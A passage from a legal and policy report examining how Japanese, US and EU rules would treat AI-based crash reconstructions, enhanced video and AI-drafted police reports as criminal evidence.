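The court could exclude the reconstructed movement as irrelevant. According to the Oxford survey, the Supreme Court requires scientific evidence to have a scientific basis for its underlying principle and a reliable method that was properly used in the case. Evidence from a "black box" may fail this test, according to the survey, because nobody can verify its reliability.

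Speed measurement from video easily meets the requirement of a scientific basis because it rests on geometry. The MPD's trial could provide evidence that its method is reliable if the police publish the error rates. To show that the method was used properly, the analyst would need the frame times, matched points and check points from the particular case. A generated movement would have trouble meeting the reliability requirement, because even if a model often produces realistic driving, that does not show it can recover what a particular driver did.

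### One diagram, three witnesses

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb, crosses one lane and is hit just as they enter the next. A security camera films the car, but the pedestrian only comes into view at the impact. The police produce a single diagram, and the defence objects to it.

| Element in the diagram | Source | Likely rule | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane width of 3.5 metres | An officer's measurement | Article 321, paragraph 3 | The officer |
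| Car's speed of 58 km/h, plus or minus 3 | An analyst's calculation from the footage | Article 321, paragraph 4 | The analyst |
| Pedestrian walked straight across at 1.4 metres per second | A bystander's account | The 2005 decision | The bystander |

The officer and the analyst can testify to how they prepared their parts, but neither saw the pedestrian cross. The prosecutor would normally have to call the bystander to prove the pedestrian's path. The diagram could then help clarify the bystander's testimony, as the photographs did in the 2011 case.

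The pedestrian's path may also decide whether the driver was at fault. At 1.4 metres per second, the pedestrian would have taken 2.5 seconds to cross the lane. The car would have covered 40 metres in that time. With a reaction time of one second and hard braking, it could have stopped in

16.1 + 16.1² ÷ (2 × 7) = 35 metres

so an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. If the pedestrian ran at 3 metres per second, they would have crossed the lane in 1.2 seconds, while the car covered only 19 metres. Even an attentive driver would have hit them at more than 50 km/h.

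The range in the speed estimate does not change either conclusion. At 61 km/h the car would have needed 37 metres to stop, and it would have had 42 metres if the pedestrian was walking. Arguing at length in court over the analyst's 3 km/h uncertainty would therefore miss the main weakness in the diagram.

If the bystander remembers only that the pedestrian "crossed the road", and the operator or the software chose the walking pace, no witness can support that pace. The analyst can testify that the pace was an assumption, but that is not evidence of what the pedestrian did. The diagram should show both possibilities or leave the path out.

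### What the defence can obtain

The defence has its strongest disclosure rights in cases that go through a pre-trial procedure for identifying the issues and evidence. The procedure is compulsory for lay-judge trials, in which members of the public decide the case with professional judges. Dangerous driving causing death is tried this way, but negligent driving causing death is not. In a negligence case, the defence can ask for the procedure or the court can order it. Without it, the defence depends more on what the prosecutor discloses voluntarily.

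According to the judicial training institute's manual, the prosecutor in the procedure must disclose all the evidence they plan to use and, on request, a list of the other evidence they hold. The defence can also request certain types of material, including exhibits, inspection records and expert reports, if the material is important for testing a particular piece of prosecution evidence. Once the defence has stated its own case, it can request other evidence related to that case. When the defence requests either kind of evidence, the prosecutor must weigh the defence's need against any harm from disclosure, and the court can settle disputes.

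The duty extends beyond the prosecutor's own files. The manual cites a 2007 Supreme Court decision that the duty covers material made or obtained during the investigation if public officials hold it as part of their duties and the prosecutor can easily get it. Data on an MPD server should usually qualify, but data that exists only at a private supplier may not.

Applied to an AI reconstruction, the rules would probably work as follows:

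| Material | Likely basis for disclosure | Possible obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Original footage | Exhibit | The police may no longer have it |
| Point cloud and check points | Inspection record or expert report | The raw data may be at the mapping company |
| Settings and operator's log | Evidence related to the defence's case | The defence may first have to say what it thinks went wrong |
| Software and AI model | Uncertain | The supplier may hold them or object that they are trade secrets |

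Original files can be missing by the time the defence asks for them. In a disclosure ruling from late 2008, published by the Courts of Japan, the court refused a defence request for the original digital files of photographs of a crime scene and a body because the investigators no longer held them. The court also doubted that the defence needed the files, since it had already received the original inspection record and expert report.

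That reasoning would be much less convincing for a reconstruction made from video. A printed photograph can be enough to show a room, but a printed video frame does not show whether the camera recorded 14 or 15 frames a second. A defence expert could not repeat the speed calculation if the police kept only the finished animation.

Logs are less certain to count as exhibits. In another 2008 ruling, a court refused to treat a police officer's interview notes as an exhibit because their written content mattered, not their existence or condition. A prosecutor could make the same argument about a software log. Rulings on working notes have varied, though, and one on 6 August 2008 ordered the disclosure of the relevant parts of an officer's notebook.

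If the log does not count as an exhibit, the defence can request it to support a claim that the operator used the wrong frame rate, but may need the log to discover that mistake. UNAFEI, a United Nations institute in Tokyo that trains criminal justice officials, explains that disclosure by type is meant to help the accused choose a defence strategy. On that view, the prosecutor should hand over the settings before the defence has to commit to one. The MPD could avoid the dispute by attaching the log to every expert report.

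After the pre-trial procedure, neither side can normally request new evidence unless it had an unavoidable reason for not requesting it earlier. A defence expert would therefore need the files early enough to repeat the analysis before the procedure ends.

A 2025 law on digitising criminal procedure should make that easier. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, the defence will be able to inspect evidence online and avoid copying costs that can reach millions of yen. The law should be fully in force by the end of March 2027, a few months before the Tokyo trial begins. It covers access to files but gives the defence no specific right to a supplier's software.

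### Japan's rules on AI in criminal justice

Japan passed its first law devoted to AI, the AI Promotion Act, on 28 May 2025. It covers AI use in general, including by the police, but has no provisions on criminal proceedings. It establishes a national plan and a government headquarters for AI policy, and relies on voluntary cooperation instead of penalties. The government's separate guidelines for businesses are not binding either.

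As of July 2026, the Oxford survey reported no guidelines on responsible AI use for Japanese police, prosecutors or courts. It also found no police training on the admissibility or value of AI-derived evidence, although officers receive other training on cyber cases. The MPD would have to provide that training before its officers testify about the new system.

More specific rules may come from the government's second AI plan, adopted on 14 July 2026, which calls for a review of laws, guidelines and operating rules across ministries. The review is meant to speed up the use of AI, so it will not necessarily add safeguards for defendants. The Supreme Court's research meetings in early 2026 reached a consensus against using AI in judges' decision-making, but they dealt mainly with summarising and organising material in civil cases. They did not address how judges should assess AI evidence from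 the police.

The police have publicly favoured new investigative methods, for example in the National Police Agency's dashcam handbook. This gives a reason for the Tokyo plan, but the handbook sets no standard for AI.

Lawyers' groups have been more cautious about police technology. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations has warned that facial recognition without clear legal limits could invade privacy and lead to a surveillance society. In 2025, a federation working group advised members to watch for false output when they use generative AI in their own work. Neither position concerns crash reconstruction, but Niwa proposed to the lawyers' study group in Aichi that police should attach a technical specification to 3D maps, which is closer to the issues a defence lawyer would face in Tokyo.

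### Civil and insurance disputes

The same crash may also lead to a civil claim for compensation, where the hearsay rule does not apply. A civil judge could therefore consider a reconstruction that a criminal court excludes, but might give it little weight.

The parties may have trouble getting the police's reconstruction. *最高裁民訴事例研究 四一五*, a Keio University commentary, discusses a 2007 Supreme Court decision in a suit against the state over an arrest and detention. The court found that the state had exceeded or abused its discretion by refusing to produce a criminal complaint and the victim's statement. Civil courts can therefore override such a refusal, but a claimant may have to litigate for each document.

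The law makes the records of concluded criminal trials open in principle, but legal and practical restrictions often still make them hard to access (Onuki, 2021). Onuki had to challenge a prosecutor's restrictions in the Fukuoka District Court to see records for research.

The Supreme Court has held that paragraph 4 of Article 321 covers a report by an expert in a separate civil case, so a court expert's reconstruction from a compensation suit could also be used in a criminal trial. The decision does not automatically cover an analysis that an insurer commissions for itself.

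Insurers can use a reconstruction to negotiate a settlement without satisfying any court's rules of evidence. Fujitsu promotes its dashcam analysis to them as objective and uniform, since manual assessments vary between employees. Uniformity would help an insurer treat similar claims alike. But if the software misjudges the speed of every small car in the same way, the error will affect all their drivers, and most of them will have no expert to check the result.

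## How courts elsewhere treat enhanced video and computer reconstructions

In *State v. Puloka*, a shooting case in the United States, a trial judge ruled on a video that AI software had altered. The video was short and blurry, like those crash investigators often have to work with.

### The enhanced video in State v. Puloka

On 26 September 2021, Joshua Puloka shot three people dead and injured two others outside a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington. A bystander filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. The unaltered clip was already in evidence, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, but the defence also wanted to show the jury a clearer version.

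The defence's expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, ran the clip through Topaz Video AI, a program that sharpens and enlarges video, and then through the editing program Adobe Premiere Pro. This made the original's fuzzy, blocky edges crisp and smooth. Racherbaeumer had worked with video since 1993 but acknowledged that he had no forensic training, according to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*.

The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst. The Seattle television station KING 5 reported in *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* that he testified the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. Fredericks called it a fake video that made forensic analysis impossible, and said forensic video experts neither knew nor had reviewed the enhancement method.

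The number of pixels is the weaker part of that argument, because any video player also adds pixels when it enlarges a small video to fill a large screen, usually by averaging nearby ones. An AI enhancer calculates the new pixels from patterns in its training videos, so it can draw a sharp edge where the camera recorded a blur. In a crash video enlarged by the same amount, a brake lamp recorded in 6 pixels would be shown in 96, and the training videos could determine whether it looked lit.

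Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version on 29 March 2024, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*. Washington's courts use the Frye test, under which a new scientific method must be generally accepted by the relevant experts. The law firm Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that film-makers widely use Topaz, but McCullough held that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it.

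McCullough also wrote, in a passage Gizmodo quoted, that the software used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". The judge expected the enhanced video to confuse the issues, muddle the eyewitness testimony and lead to a long side dispute about the software.

Both sides used the original clip at the trial. The jury convicted Puloka on all eight counts in early May 2024, according to the Kent Reporter's *King County jury convicts man in 2021 Des Moines triple murder*. The court sentenced him to life without parole on 21 June, as KING 5's *Man who killed 3 people outside Des Moines sports bar sentenced* reported.

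A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and this one depended partly on what forensic analysts accepted in 2024. Analysts could come to accept an enhancer after proper tests.

### Animations and simulations

American courts had dealt with computer-made films of accidents for decades before *Puloka*. They generally distinguish an animation, which illustrates what a witness says, from a simulation, which calculates what happened.

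A film drawn to show what an eyewitness described, such as a car drifting across the centre line, is an animation. The witness has to confirm that it shows their account fairly and accurately. In US federal courts, Rule of Evidence 107 has covered such illustrative aids since December 2024. They are not evidence, and jurors normally cannot take them into the jury room.

If an analyst enters the 15-metre skid mark from the earlier example into a program that calculates the car's speed and draws the car moving at that speed, the film becomes a simulation. It now contains a conclusion that no eyewitness supplied. The party offering it must prove that the program is reliable, that the inputs are right and that the analyst used the program properly. The other side can challenge the friction value the analyst assumed as well as the program.

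In *Clark v. Cantrell* (2000), a lawsuit over a road collision, the Supreme Court of South Carolina upheld a judge's refusal to admit an animation because it did not accurately represent the evidence it was meant to illustrate. The court required an animation to be authentic, relevant, faithful to the underlying evidence and more helpful than misleading.

The distinction works less well for a film that combines both kinds of material, as the diagram with three witnesses did. A lawyer who calls the whole film an illustration could show the jury a calculated speed without proving that the program works.

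### Whether animations sway jurors

The Tennessee Supreme Court warned in *State v. Farner* (2001), a case about a fatal drag race, that jurors may find a lifelike animation so persuasive that they can no longer picture the event happening differently.

In *Computer-Animated Displays and the Jury* (1997), Saul Kassin and Meghan Dunn had mock jurors watch a trial and decide whether a man who fell to his death from a building had slipped or jumped. The physical evidence, including where the body landed, favoured one explanation or the other. Some participants only heard this evidence described, while others also saw an animation.

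In the first experiment, the animation was neutral, and people who saw it reached verdicts that fitted the physical evidence better. In the second, the animation showed one side's version of the fall, and people who saw it were more likely to reach verdicts that contradicted the physical evidence.

The effect may be weaker for traffic accidents. In *The Jury Persuaded (and Not)* (2006), Dunn, Peter Salovey and Neal Feigenson compared animations with static diagrams in a plane crash case and a car crash case. The animation influenced verdicts in the plane crash case but not in the car crash case. This may be because most people can already picture a car crash but need help picturing a plane crash.

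That is mildly reassuring, but the graphics were crude by today's standards. No participant in these experiments saw a film that placed cars with calculated movements in a photorealistic model of the actual street, as Tokyo's system might. The professional judges who sit with Japan's lay judges may also be harder to sway, though the experiments cannot show that either.

### Proposed Rule 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. If an expert relies on AI, the court can examine the AI under that rule. But it is unclear whether the rule applies when a police officer who does not understand the software presents its result. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to cover such cases.

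The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025, with the Department of Justice dissenting, to publish a draft, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The draft would apply Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The public could comment until 16 February 2026.

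The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the proposed rule, arguing that AI output often functions like expert testimony and should face the same scrutiny. Civil liberties lawyers and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases.

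Some opponents saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. Many commenters objected to the wording. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that "machine-generated", taken literally, covers an ordinary computer printout. Others feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her reply is persuasive, because a rule that sets conditions for such evidence can hardly make it easier to use than no clear rule does.

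The committee revised the draft in May 2026. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the new text, which replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence". The party offering the output would have to establish that it

- will help the judge or jury
- is based on sufficient facts or data
- is the product of reliable principles and methods
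- reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

An expert would ordinarily need to explain how the system produced the result. In "exceptional circumstances" a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice.

The draft's explanatory note would be useful to the MPD even though it has no force in Japan. It tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in conditions similar to those of the case, whether its records are enough to reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, judges should usually exclude that result, unless an expert can show how developers trained the system and that it rarely errs.

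Furman also describes a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item of evidence, even in part, would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely authentic than not. A driver who suspected that software had added brake lights to a security video could meet the first requirement by showing that the original frames lack them, but only if the police had kept the original.

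Neither rule is close to taking effect. The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the revised Rule 707 for comment. It also kept the deepfake rule in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey had reported dealing with the issue. It planned an October symposium on whether either rule is necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years away at the earliest. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

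In a forthcoming article, Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). An officer could then repeat a chatbot's conclusion in court only if an exception applied, as with a stranger's statement. The committee had considered the hearsay rule a poor fit, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine software. Bellin answers that the hearsay framework already has ways to sort reliable statements from unreliable ones. A similar extension could fill the gap in Japan, where a movement invented by a generative model may not count as anyone's statement under Article 321.

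### The EU's AI Act

The American rules apply when someone offers evidence in court, whereas the EU's AI Act regulates the tool itself. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act would not cover a Japanese force using the system in Tokyo, but it would cover a Munich police force that bought the same software.

Annex III of the EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) lists high-risk uses. The most relevant is point 6(c), which covers AI that law enforcement authorities use "to evaluate the reliability of evidence" when they investigate or prosecute crimes. Whether that includes crash reconstruction depends on what the provider intends the system to do.

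A program that only measures a car's speed produces new evidence, so on a narrow reading it does not evaluate the reliability of existing evidence. But it does if police use it to check whether a driver's account fits the footage. The European Commission gives the related example of software that detects manipulated security camera footage. Testing what drivers and witnesses say is a main purpose of reconstruction, so a provider would be unwise to assume that its system falls outside point 6(c).

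The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* mentions purely preparatory work, such as classifying documents. Software that redraws an officer's measurements might qualify, but that would be hard to argue for software that calculates the speed on which a charge depends.

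Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines* explains that adding a human reviewer would not change the classification. Human oversight is itself one of the duties for high-risk systems.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training and test data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and state the system's accuracy. It must also assess the system against these requirements before selling it. The police would have to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months, and assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. Six months is short for criminal evidence, since a trial may begin much later.

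These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A European system that started on Tokyo's schedule, in January 2028, would therefore have to comply from its first day. For systems already on the market before the deadline, public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to comply, a date also given in datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

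The European Commission's guidance on these categories, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), could still change. The Commission presented the draft on 19 May, and even a final version would not be binding, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what point 6(c) means.

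### Police reports drafted by AI

The written report that accompanies a reconstruction can also contain invented details. Some American police forces use software that drafts reports from the audio of officers' body cameras, and the officers then check and sign them. In Heber City, Utah, the software produced a draft in which an officer turned into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background.

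Any officer would notice the frog, but a sentence such as "the driver said he was looking at his phone" is far more dangerous because it sounds like something an officer would write. Once the officer signs the report, it looks like the officer's own record of what the driver said.

California now requires police to disclose when AI drafted a report and to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report. If Tokyo's system ever produces text for inspection reports, the MPD could do the same. A defence lawyer could then compare the draft with the signed version to see whether the officer corrected anything.

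### One reconstruction under each rule

Suppose police reconstruct a crash from one blurry security video. An AI enhancer sharpens the car's brake lights, which then look unlit. Tracking software calculates a speed of 58 km/h. The car then passes behind a parked van, and a generative model fills the gap by showing the car continuing without braking.

| Rule | Sharpened brake lamps | Speed of 58 km/h | Generated movement behind the van |
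|---|---|---|---|
| Frye test, as in *Puloka* | Probably excluded unless forensic video analysts accept the enhancer | Probably admitted if they accept the tracking method | Probably excluded |
| Animation or simulation | Neither category fits an altered recording well | Simulation: police must prove the program and the inputs | Animation if a witness saw it; otherwise it has nothing to illustrate |
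| Revised draft of Rule 707, if no expert testifies | Police need tests on similarly blurry footage | Police need error rates for similar cameras and conditions | Very hard to satisfy, since many movements would fit the gap |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | The original frames could support a challenge | Little use, since a wrong calculation is not a fabricated recording | Relevant if police present the film as a real recording |

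The AI Act is not in the table because it does not determine what evidence a court may admit. A judge could still exclude a speed estimate from a system that fully complies with the Act. The Act also does not itself exclude evidence from a system that breaks its rules, so national courts would have to decide what to do with that evidence.

Draft Rule 707 would also apply less often than its text might suggest. If the police call an analyst who can explain the tracking software, Rule 702 already covers the evidence of the 58 km/h speed. The proposed rule would matter most if the only witness were an officer who had loaded the video and copied down the number.
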